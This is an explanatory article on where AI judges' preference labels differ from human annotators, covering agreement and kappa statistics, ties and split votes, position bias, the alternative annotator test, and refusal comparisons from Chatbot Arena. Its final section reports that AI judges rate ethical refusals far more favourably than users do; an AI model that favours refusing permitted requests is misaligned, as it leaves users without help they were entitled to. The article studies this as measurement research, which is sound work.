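# Which preference comparisons AI judges get wrong relative to human annotators

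## How a judge's preference label is compared with a human one

A preference comparison, or pair, consists of a prompt and two responses to it. An annotator reads both responses and labels the pair by picking the better one or declaring a tie. Developers of language models need many of these labels. Collecting them from people takes time and money, so many developers and researchers now use a language model, called an AI judge, instead. The judge's label often matches the one a person would give. Researchers have looked for mismatches in near-ties, refusals, creative writing, expert subjects and long responses, and some have tried to predict them before anyone labels the pair.

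A judge's label is compared with a human reference, which may be one person's choice, a majority vote or an expert's verdict. The reference can itself be mistaken, so calling the judge wrong on a pair means only that its label differs from the reference.

### What the labels are for and how a judge produces them

Developers use preference labels to train reward models, which score responses, and then train chatbots to produce responses that score highly. Researchers also use preference labels to rank whole systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) adds a third use, building datasets from the judge's labels.

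A ranking usually comes out of the labels by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each item i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two items of equal strength each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The stronger item's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best account for all the labels together. Reward-model training commonly uses the same formula, with the model's score in place of the strength. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) explains that a judge's random flips between items of nearly equal strength average out, while its errors on pairs with a large gap in strength tend to push an item's score in one direction.

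The standard way of prompting a judge comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper's pairwise prompt contains the user's question, both answers, and instructions to act as an impartial judge, to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The model writes a short explanation, then a code for the first answer, the second answer or a tie.

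In single-response scoring, the judge rates one answer at a time from 1 to 10. Comparing the ratings of two answers gives a preference label, with equal ratings counted as a tie. Scoring scales better than judging pairs directly, since a hundred systems need only 100 ratings per prompt but form 4,950 pairs. However, it can miss small differences between two answers.

### Agreement rate, ties and kappa

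The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two labellers give the same label. The best-known figure comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students whom the researchers counted as experts, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with these experts over 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. This result did much to gain acceptance for AI judges, but the figure depends on one way of handling ties, as the first-turn figures show.

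| Labellers (MT-Bench, first turn, 2023) | Ties counted | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pairwise prompt, and one expert | 66% of 1,343 votes | 85% of 859 votes |
| GPT-4, single-response scoring, and one expert | 60% of 1,280 votes | 85% of 739 votes |
| Two experts | 63% of 721 votes | 81% of 479 votes |
| Two labellers guessing at random | 33% | 50% |

Dropping ties discards more than a third of the votes in the first row, specifically those where somebody found the choice hard. On the second turn, GPT-4 agreed with experts more often than they agreed with each other only when ties were dropped. With ties counted, the rates were 66% and 67%, respectively.

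Dropping ties also makes inconsistent judges look better. Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie whenever a judge changed its verdict after the two answers swapped places, so dropping ties removes those verdicts from the count. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, GPT-3.5's agreement with the human votes was four points below GPT-4's when ties were dropped (83% against 87%) and ten points below when they were counted (54% against 64%).

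Some agreement would occur even if both labellers ignored the responses. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, subtracts it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If A, B and tie are equally common, pₑ is one third, and GPT-4's 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49. With ties dropped and A and B equally common, pₑ is one half, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

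Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. In SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, human raters gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A judge that gave every summary the top score would agree with them 89% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

Results are confusing when one statistic leaves out ties and another counts them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026. On MT-Bench they report agreement rates of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance cannot explain all of it, because 85% agreement with a chance rate (pₑ) of one third would still give a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement rate leaves out pairs that the human labeller called a tie, while their kappa appears to count them. GPT-4's 66% agreement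 in 2023 already implied a kappa of about 0.49, which is within the range they report. On RewardBench, whose pairs have no ties, the average gap between agreement and kappa is 10 points, compared with 39 on MT-Bench.

### Why beating human–human agreement proves little

In a hypothetical set of response pairs, 70% of people prefer response A in each pair, 30% prefer response B, and a judge always picks A.

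- It agrees with a randomly chosen annotator 70% of the time.
- It agrees with the majority of three annotators whenever at least two of them prefer A, which happens with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%.
- Two randomly chosen annotators agree with each other when both prefer A or both prefer B: 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

The judge's agreement with single annotators is 12 points higher than human–human agreement, and its agreement with a majority of three is 20 points higher. Against a majority of five, its rate would rise to 83.7%, even though neither the judge nor the annotators have changed. These rates also don't show that A is the better response. They would be the same if A contained a false claim that 70% of readers overlook.

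Zheng and colleagues noted that a judge that sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. In a test of how persuasive arguments are, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people agreed on 56% of pairs of arguments, while an AI judge matched the human majority on 72%. Part of the increase comes from the voting alone. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares individual coders with majorities of three and finds that using the majority raises agreement with language models by an average of 0.08 in Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. It warns that a majority may override a defensible minority reading.

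*Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports that Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, had a kappa of 0.813 with human annotators, above the human–human average of 0.801, and classes it as "super-consistent". On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same model had a kappa of 0.27, the lowest of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested. The two benchmarks pose different tasks, so the figures do not contradict each other, but they show that a judge can agree with people more than people agree among themselves on one benchmark and still do poorly at identifying correct answers on another.

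### Judge error, human error and a different reference

Sometimes the judge is plainly wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a word problem about a bookshop bill that comes to $280, with two candidate answers, $115 and $295. GPT-4 judged $295 correct and supported it with the sum 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When asked the question on its own, it answered $280, so the wrong answers in the prompt had evidently misled it. The researchers tested ten mathematics questions, each with the candidate answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 cases. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately, it accepted an incorrect answer in 3.

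Human annotators also make mistakes. When an MT-Bench labeller disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the labeller GPT-4's written judgement and asked whether it was reasonable. Labellers said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of these had presumably missed something in the answers, but others were probably just persuaded, because they read only GPT-4's fluent argument for one side.

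A third possibility is that the judge and the human annotators apply different standards and neither is wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge whose outputs agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, while the same outputs agreed with the majority of experts in 51%. Hiring experts instead of crowdworkers can also change a judge's score. Written criteria often don't prevent this difference in standards. Chehbouni and colleagues found that, of three studies that asked judges to rate "fluency" on SummEval, only one used the definition given to the human raters.

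With a single human label per pair, these three cases look alike. Telling them apart requires either an independently known right answer, which questions of taste don't have, or several labels per pair, which at least show whether people agree. The shortage of such labels also makes judges harder to compare. On MT-Bench, 2026 judges score no higher than GPT-4 did in 2023, although their kappas on JudgeBench range from 0.27 to 0.88. The most likely reason is that disagreement among the human voters limits how high a judge can score on MT-Bench. With ties dropped, an individual expert matched the expert majority only 90% of the time.

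### Position bias

An AI judge may favour a response because of its position in the prompt. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 preferred whichever of two answers about business etiquette in Japan came first, and both times its stated reason was that this answer was more detailed. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, to produce pairs of very similar answers, and showed the judges every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 for 24%. When the order changed the verdict, the judges mostly favoured the first answer. Similar answers make this a hard test, since verdicts change far less often when one response is clearly better.

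Newer judges still have this problem, though its strength and direction vary. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses containing advertisements, found that eight judges changed their verdict an average of 31% of the time when the order of the responses was swapped. The most consistent judge did so 24% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured inconsistency rates from 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76% for the small Llama 3 8B.

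Judges with a position bias do not always favour the first response. In *BayesJudge* (2026), a study on SummEval, swapping the order of the responses changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 comparisons. The model chose whichever response came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in one. Norman and colleagues found only a slight bias in the same model on MT-Bench, so a measurement on one task does not carry over to another.

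Repeating a comparison with the responses in the same order will not expose position bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts from run to run (reliability 0.992) but had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges.

Showing each pair in both orders controls for position bias. If the judge picks the same response twice, the label stands; if not, testers usually record a tie. Showing each pair once, in random order, takes half as many judgments. Over thousands of pairs, the bias cancels out of a system's average, but it remains in each individual label, so this method is unsuitable for finding out which pairs a judge gets wrong. A fixed order is worse still. RewardBench stores the preferred response first in every pair, so a judge that favors the first position would look accurate unless the tester shuffled the order, as Norman and colleagues did.

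### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical procedure for deciding whether a judge can replace human annotators, since neither a high agreement rate with humans nor a rate above that between humans settles the question. The procedure needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have labelled.

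1. Set one annotator aside. On each item, compute the share of the remaining annotators whose label the judge matches, and the share that the absent annotator matches.
2. Count the items on which the judge does at least as well as the absent annotator, and those on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Items on which they are level enter both counts.
3. Test whether the judge's proportion exceeds the annotator's proportion minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of machine labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
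4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were tested on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. None passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had earlier seemed to match the experts. This version of the MT-Bench data counted ties and averaged only about two labels per item, so excluding one annotator often left only one other person to compare with. The failures there show that the evidence fell short of the test's threshold, but not that the models were worse than the experts.

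Passing the test also has limits, because a judge can pass and still miss the majority vote on many pairs. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge by their measure always predicts the majority vote. The judge in the 70/30 example misses the majority vote of three annotators on 21.6% of pairs. Even so, it does at least as well as the absent annotator on 97% of items, while the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 85%. Given enough items, the judge would pass with no allowance at all, even with the false claims included.

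A pass also doesn't show how the judge does on particular items, because the procedure averages over the whole dataset. Suppose a set of 100 pairs includes ten poems. The three annotators agree on every poem and the judge picks the other response, while the judge and annotators score equally on the remaining 90 pairs. The judge then trails each annotator by 0.10, which is significantly less than the expert allowance of 0.2, so it still passes. The results were similar on a set of skin-lesion images. Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all the annotators on the whole set, but the models in general did well on colour and struggled with shape features such as asymmetry.

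Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each aspect or domain separately. To do this, someone must guess beforehand which groups of items matter and collect enough labels in each group. The standard form of the test requires at least 30 labels per annotator in each group.

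## Ties and split votes: MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and Chatbot Arena

Annotators may not produce a clear winner, either because most of them find the two responses equal or almost equal (a near-tie) or because they prefer different responses, often strongly (a split pair). An AI judge that picks a winner on a near-tie reports a difference that most annotators don't see. On a split pair, its choice agrees with some annotators and disagrees with others.

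The agreement rate treats the two cases very differently. The table gives, for four hypothetical annotators, the share whose label the judge would match.

| Votes of the four annotators | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Judge calls a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A (agreed winner) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| tie, tie, tie, A (near-tie) | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| A, A, A, B (split, with a majority) | 75% | 25% | 0% |
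| A, A, B, B (evenly split) | 50% | 50% | 0% |

When two responses are nearly tied, a judge matches the most annotators by calling a tie. When annotators disagree about which response is better, a tie matches none of them, and the judge matches the most by siding with the majority. If the annotators divide evenly, no label can match more than half of them.

Some researchers would still like judges to call a tie on split pairs, to show that people are divided. The label would then cover both pairs where hardly any annotators have a preference and pairs where nearly all do but disagree on which response is better. Averaging ratings also hides this difference. If two annotators rate response A two points higher than B and two rate it two points lower, the mean difference is zero, the same as if all four had called a tie.

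### How researchers identified split pairs

Preference datasets have usually included only one label per pair, either from a single annotator or from a majority vote, which hides any disagreement between annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released and analysed the individual labels behind two public datasets, with help from the datasets' creators.

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, four annotators from a pool of 189 recruited through the website Prolific picked the better response or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs. Its annotators, roughly 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States, rated responses individually rather than comparing them directly. Three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues derived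 preferences from the difference between the two responses' ratings, treating one point as slight and two or more as significant.

They then looked for pairs on which annotators disagreed about the better response, and dropped those on which every annotator had only a slight preference or none. Two slight votes for A and two slight votes for B therefore don't make a split pair, but a significant vote for A and a slight vote for B do. By this rule 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 are split pairs. A stricter version requires at least one significant vote for each response. It covers 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs that the researchers held back for testing and 69 of the 576 from HelpSteer2. (The paper's text puts the MultiPref share at 0.11%, which must be a slip.)

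The difference between 39% and 24% doesn't show that one annotator pool was more divided than the other. People who compare two responses side by side may notice differences they would miss when rating each one separately, and the prompts differ too. The share of split pairs also rises with the number of annotators per pair. If 80% of people strongly prefer A and 20% strongly prefer B, three annotators will disagree 48% of the time, four 59% and five 67%.

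The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high annotator disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them. A judge tested on the standard release is therefore given an easier set of pairs than the annotators were.

### Ten causes of split preferences

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen split pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the list in the same way. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

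| Cause | What the annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is more appealing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume in the reader | 10% | 10% |
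| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies declining | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to say that the task is impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Compliance against refusal | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal against refusal | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake is present, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response gave a 356-word numbered list of considerations, from style to personal preference. The other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Both responses are sensible, and which one is better depends on how much the reader wanted to read. Other researchers had found that annotators as a group prefer longer responses. Zhang and colleagues add that individuals often disagree about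 length, so a judge that consistently favours detail always sides with the annotators who prefer longer responses.

HelpSteer2 includes an underspecified task in which a user typed, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response was an in-character description of a robust server that performs well under load. The other agreed to pretend, printed the command prompt of PostgreSQL, a database program, and waited for input. The request doesn't specify which the user wanted, so an annotator who expected a speech would prefer the first response, and one who wanted to type in database commands would prefer the second.

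Zhang and colleagues conclude that most split votes come from differences in taste and interpretation, and that more than 75% of them involve causes such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt. This matters for training because the usual methods treat a dissenting vote as noise. But the evidence for the causes is fairly weak. The researchers inferred the annotators' reasons from the responses, and agreed only moderately on them (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The sample is also too small to distinguish, say, 10% from 14%.

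The paper gives too little attention to the split pairs that involve errors, which make up 14% of split pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In some of these pairs, one response is worse, and the vote split because some annotators missed the mistake. A judge that spots the mistake and picks the better response is doing what people would want, even though half of the annotators may have voted the other way. A judge that called a tie on every split pair would get these cases wrong.

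### How often a judge names a winner

Zhang and colleagues then gave pairs from both datasets to an AI judge, using the prompt from Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark associated with Chatbot Arena. They don't name the judge's model, so the results are for one unidentified judge from about 2024. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner, regardless of which response it picked.

| Kind of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
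|---|---|---|
| Agreed winner: no annotator preferred the response that the majority rejected | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie: most annotators called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Split pair | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Split pair with significant votes on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often when people were divided as when they agreed on one. The gap was less than one percentage point, and with 178 split pairs and 127 agreed winners in the test set, a gap of up to ten points could be chance. On agreed ties, the judge named a winner about 30 points less often, far too large a drop to be chance. The judge therefore detected near-ties to some extent but showed no sign of detecting splits, probably because the text shows how similar two responses are but not whether readers will disagree about them. The 356-word and 53-word answers about necklaces, for example,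 give a judge plenty of differences on which to base a verdict.

The pattern is weaker in HelpSteer2. The rate for split pairs is seven points below the rate for agreed winners and five above the rate for agreed ties, but with 147 split pairs neither gap is reliable. The judge named a winner on more than half of the agreed ties, so here it had trouble even with near-ties. HelpSteer2's ties may be harder to recognise because they come from equal ratings on a five-point scale. Two responses can both deserve a 4 and still differ in ways an annotator would have noticed when comparing them.

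These rates show how often the judge named a winner, not whether it chose the response annotators preferred, so a judge that named the losing response on every agreed pair would score just as well in the first row. They also show a third kind of departure from the annotators. Where annotators agreed on a winner, the judge named none on 27% of MultiPref pairs and 35% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Reward models trained on human labels behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues trained one from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on MultiPref's majority labels. The average probability it gave to the response it scored higher was 79% on agreed winners, 80% on split pairs and 82% on pairs with significant votes on both sides, against 66% on agreed ties. Training on every individual label instead lowered these figures to 67%, 66%, 69% and 58%, but those for split pairs were still close to those for agreed winners.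 Using the gap between the two responses' scores to detect split pairs did slightly worse than guessing. A chatbot trained against such a model gets as much reward for a response that only some people prefer as for one that everyone prefers.

Judges can also consistently favour the same side. The researchers looked at underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a collection of requests that a chatbot should not simply carry out as written. A judge scoring responses one at a time gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings of the prompt and 6.94 to responses that asked the user what was meant. On WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, they found six underspecified prompts on which one of the chatbots asked for clarification, and the clarifying response lost five times. Six cases are too few to prove much, and neither test recorded what users preferred. But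 if people disagree about whether a question is a good answer, a judge with a fixed preference will repeatedly side against the same group. The judge also mostly favoured responses that complied over refusals.

### GPT-4.1 and the voters of Search Arena

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, called far fewer ties than human voters did. The votes came from Search Arena, an offshoot of Chatbot Arena in which both chatbots search the web before they answer. The comparison covered 5,103 battles, each with one question and one answer from each chatbot. Voters found the two answers equally good in 20.5% of the battles and equally bad in another 11.4%, while GPT-4.1 called a tie in 4.25%.

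The set-up discouraged ties in two ways. The researchers instructed the judge, GPT-4.1, to call a tie if both answers cited the same sources and offered nearly identical information. This instruction didn't cover different answers that were equally useful or equally useless. They also showed GPT-4.1 each pair only once, in random order, so a verdict that would have changed if the answers had been swapped still counted as a win for one side.

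In the roughly 3,475 battles with a human winner, GPT-4.1 chose the other response 1,102 times. The researchers compared this with a second method, which also uses GPT-4.1 but doesn't ask it to pick a winner. This method breaks the relevant information into separate facts, about 12 per battle, and checks which of them each answer contains. The answer with the higher score wins, unless the scores are within 0.07 of each other, which counts as a tie.

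| Verdict where the voter picked a winner | GPT-4.1 as judge | Counting facts |
|---|---|---|
| Same response as the voter | 2,298 (66%) | 1,862 (54%) |
| Other response | 1,102 (32%) | 817 (24%) |
| Tie | about 75 (2%) | about 796 (23%) |

The table shows that GPT-4.1 reversed more votes than the fact-counting method, mainly because it declared fewer ties. It named a winner on about 720 more battles, matching the voter 436 more times and reversing the vote 285 more times, so about 60% of the additional verdicts were right. Leaving out each method's own ties, GPT-4.1 matched the voter on 68% of battles and fact counting on 70%, so GPT-4.1 was hardly worse at picking winners. But it gave verdicts on close calls that fact counting left as ties, and on close calls a verdict is often little better than a guess. The comparison uses totals, so it can't show how the two methods differed on particular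 battles.

The extra verdicts still help to rank chatbots, where errors partly cancel out, but they leave more individual labels reversed.

Calling too few ties also causes a second, larger group of disagreements, on battles that voters tied. GPT-4.1 called about 217 ties. If about 75 of them were on battles with a human winner, only about 142 were on the roughly 1,620 battles that voters called equally good or equally bad, so GPT-4.1 named a winner on about nine out of ten of these. Across all battles, it gave the same label as the voter about 48% of the time. The fact-counting method is not a good standard for judging tied battles either, because the researchers set its threshold so that battles tied by voters would divide about equally into wins for one side, wins for the other and ties.

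Only one user voted on each battle, so the data can't separate near-ties from pairs that would split users, and other users might have sided with the judge. The fact-counting method's results suggest that this happens, because it reversed the user's preference most often on ambiguous questions (19%) and less often on questions that needed reasoning (14%). In one battle the whole question was "Potatoes". One answer covered the vegetable's history and nutritional value, and the other covered varieties and ways to cook them. The user preferred the cooking answer and the method picked the history answer, but another user could easily have voted the other way.

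### Agreement and the size of the quality gap

If close calls cause many of the disagreements, agreement should rise as the difference between the responses grows. Zheng and colleagues found this on MT-Bench. With ties excluded, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

A judge that never read the answers could also produce part of this rise. If one model wins 95% of the human votes against another, a judge that always picks the stronger model will agree with people 95% of the time. If the models are evenly matched, the same judge will agree about half the time. GPT-4's 70% agreement on closely matched models is therefore better evidence that it read the answers than its near-perfect agreement on unequal ones. The gap between two models is also weak evidence about a particular pair of answers, because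 the weaker model sometimes gives the better one.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the gap in quality between the responses themselves. The paper studies best-of-N selection, in which a developer generates several responses to one prompt and a judge picks the best. Landesberg used prompts from Chatbot Arena, responses from versions of Meta's Llama models, and GPT-5 as the judge. Each response had a stored quality score between 0 and 1, which the paper calls the "oracle". GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs, and its accuracy rose steadily with the gap between the stored scores, from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones.

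These figures probably don't measure agreement with people. A remark in the paper's appendix implies that the stored scores are human labels, but Landesberg took them as given from an earlier project and doesn't show how they were produced. That project appears to be *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used about 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and a matching set of five response sources, including a deliberately unhelpful one. Its reference scores came from GPT-5, in the same version that the 2026 paper names as its judge. If the 2026 paper reused those scores, its accuracy figures compare GPT-5 with itself. The correlations are mixed evidence for this. In a separate test on 500 prompts, the stored scores correlated at 0.87 with scores from GPT-5.2, a closely related model, and at 0.59 with those from Claude Sonnet 4, which fits a reference produced by GPT-5. But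 the 2026 paper reports a correlation of only 0.47 for GPT-5's own single-response scores, which is hard to explain if GPT-5 also produced the reference.

The study still shows how strongly a judge's overall agreement rate depends on the mix of pairs. When the candidates were all ordinary responses, the judge's single-response scores agreed with the stored scores on which was better in 67.6% of the pairs where neither set of scores was tied. Adding pairs that included the deliberately unhelpful response raised this to 88.2%, because the judge got 98.2% of those right, while its performance on the ordinary pairs stayed the same. A judge will score highly on a benchmark that pairs good responses with obviously bad ones, regardless of how it handles near-ties.

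### Ties where people see a difference

The opposite failure is to call a tie when people see a winner. How often this happens depends heavily on how the tester asks. When GPT-5 compared Landesberg's 7,000 pairs directly, with ties allowed, it called ties on 3.9% of them. When preferences for the same pairs came from separate scores between 0 and 100, 59.8% were ties. The judge used only about 20 different values on that scale, so responses of different quality often received the same score.

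Direct comparison can break most of those ties. On 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the stored reference had a winner. When GPT-5 compared these responses directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, and the paper gives its accuracy as 78.5%. But direct comparison doesn't always help. In a trial with four candidates per prompt, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement from a random pick to perfect selection when it compared every pair of candidates, and 26.2% when it scored each candidate separately. In a pilot on 40 prompts, GPT-5 also did worse with comparisons, at 68.6% against 79.8%. When a judge names a winner on every near-tie, its wrong verdicts count toward the total along with the right ones.

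*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on passages that human assessors had graded from 0 to 3 for how well they answered a search query. The researchers paired passages from different quality groups, so one passage in each pair was always better by the human grades. Each model judged the pairs in both orders and had to choose one passage each time. If a model chose a different passage after the swap, the researchers recorded a tie.

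On the queries from 2019, between 32% and 45% of pairs ended as ties. The models chose the worse passage in both orders on only 4% to 10%. (On the 2020 queries, the paper gives a tie rate of 23.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, but the other entries in that row imply 29.8%, so the lower figure is probably a misprint.) Ties became more common as the human grades came closer together, which fits the pattern on MT-Bench. But even with the widest gap, when one passage was among the best for its query and the other was irrelevant, the models contradicted themselves on nearly a third of pairs.

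The models could not declare a tie. These ties are pairs on which a model contradicted itself when the order of the responses changed, because it chose by position. On about 75% of them, the models gave their choice a probability above 95% in both orders. A person who calls a tie usually means that the choice doesn't matter much, but such high probabilities don't indicate that. Yu and colleagues are therefore only partly right to interpret these ties as a failure to detect a difference in quality.

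Tie rates from different tests therefore can't be compared directly, as the next table shows.

| Judge | Pairs | What counted as a tie | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct comparison | Chatbot Arena prompts, 2026 | The judge declared one | 3.9% |
| GPT-4.1, direct comparison | Search Arena, 2025 | The judge declared one | 4.25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Search passages, 2026 | Different choice after a swap | 32% |
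| Mistral 7B | Search passages, 2026 | Different choice after a swap | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Search passages, 2026 | Different choice after a swap | 44% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Search passages, 2026 | Different choice after a swap | 45% |
| GPT-5, separate scores | Chatbot Arena prompts, 2026 | Equal scores | 59.8% |

GPT-5 appears at both ends of the table, on the same pairs. The four small models fall in between, but they might have declared no ties if the researchers had shown each pair once and offered a tie as an option. Likewise, counting every verdict that changed when the order was swapped as a tie would give the eight judges in LLMAdBench an average tie rate of at least 31%, however few ties they declared.

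Which judge looks most reliable also depends on the choice of method. A model that contradicts itself on a pair picks the better passage in one order and the worse passage in the other, so a tester who shows the pair once, in random order, will see it pick the worse passage half the time. Adding half of each model's ties to its clear errors gives the share of the 2019 pairs on which such a tester would see the worse passage win.

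| Judge | Worse passage chosen in both orders | Contradictory choices | Expected reversals if shown once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.0% | 45.4% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.9% | 43.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.9% | 35.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.4% | 32.0% | 26.4% |

When each pair is shown in both orders, Qwen clearly prefers the worse passage less than half as often as Llama does. This difference disappears when only one order is used. GPT-4.1's test on Search Arena showed each pair once, so an unknown share of its 1,102 reversals may be contradictory choices of this kind, which a second run with the answers swapped would have turned into ties.

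## Refusals: why studies point in opposite directions

When a chatbot declines a request, an annotator often has to compare a refusal with an answer. Studies of how AI judges handle these pairs seem to conflict. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that judges treat refusals on ethical grounds more favorably than users do. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge usually preferred the response that complied. Both findings can be true, because Pasch measured the difference between judges and people, while Zhang and colleagues recorded only which response the judge picked. Differences in prompts, judge models and annotators also explain part of the conflict.

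### Users and judges on the same refusals

Pasch took 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and kept the 49,938 that consisted of one prompt and two responses. This left out longer conversations, in which some users try to talk a model out of its safeguards. To sort the nearly 100,000 responses, Pasch used a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled examples. It separates four main groups:

- ethical refusals, which decline because the request may be harmful, illegal or inappropriate (2,655 responses);
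- technical refusals, which decline because the model lacks some ability or information, such as current news (3,202);
- disclaimers, which state an ethical or technical reservation but still answer at least in part (6,965);
- ordinary responses (87,054).

The classifier is right about 88% of the time. Its mistakes probably make users and judges look more alike than they are, because some of the responses it labels as refusals are ordinary ones, on which users and judges hardly differ.

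GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs using the MT-Bench prompt. The human reference is a single vote by the user who wrote the request.

| Response | Who decided | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Users | 36% | 33% | 31% | +3 |
| Ordinary | GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 9% | +2 |
| Ordinary | Llama 3 70B | 50% | 47% | 3% | +3 |
| Ethical refusal | Users | 8% | 51% | 41% | −43 |
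| Ethical refusal | GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | −19 |
| Ethical refusal | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | −31 |
| Technical refusal | Users | 16% | 46% | 39% | −30 |
| Technical refusal | GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% | −32 |
| Technical refusal | Llama 3 70B | 24% | 66% | 9% | −42 |

Pasch emphasises that ethical refusals won 8% of the time with users and 31% with GPT-4o. Some of that difference arises because the AI judges declared far fewer ties than users did on every kind of response, which raises win rates even for a judge that doesn't favour refusals. Wins minus losses is a fairer measure, because breaking ties at random adds as many wins as losses. Pairs of two ethical refusals also cancel out in this measure, since a win for one is a loss for the other.

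By this measure, ethical refusals did 24 points better with GPT-4o than with users, and 12 points better with Llama. Technical refusals, which also leave the request unanswered, did 2 points worse with GPT-4o and 12 points worse with Llama. The deficit shrank only for ethical refusals, whereas it would have shrunk for both kinds if the judges had just guessed more often than users.

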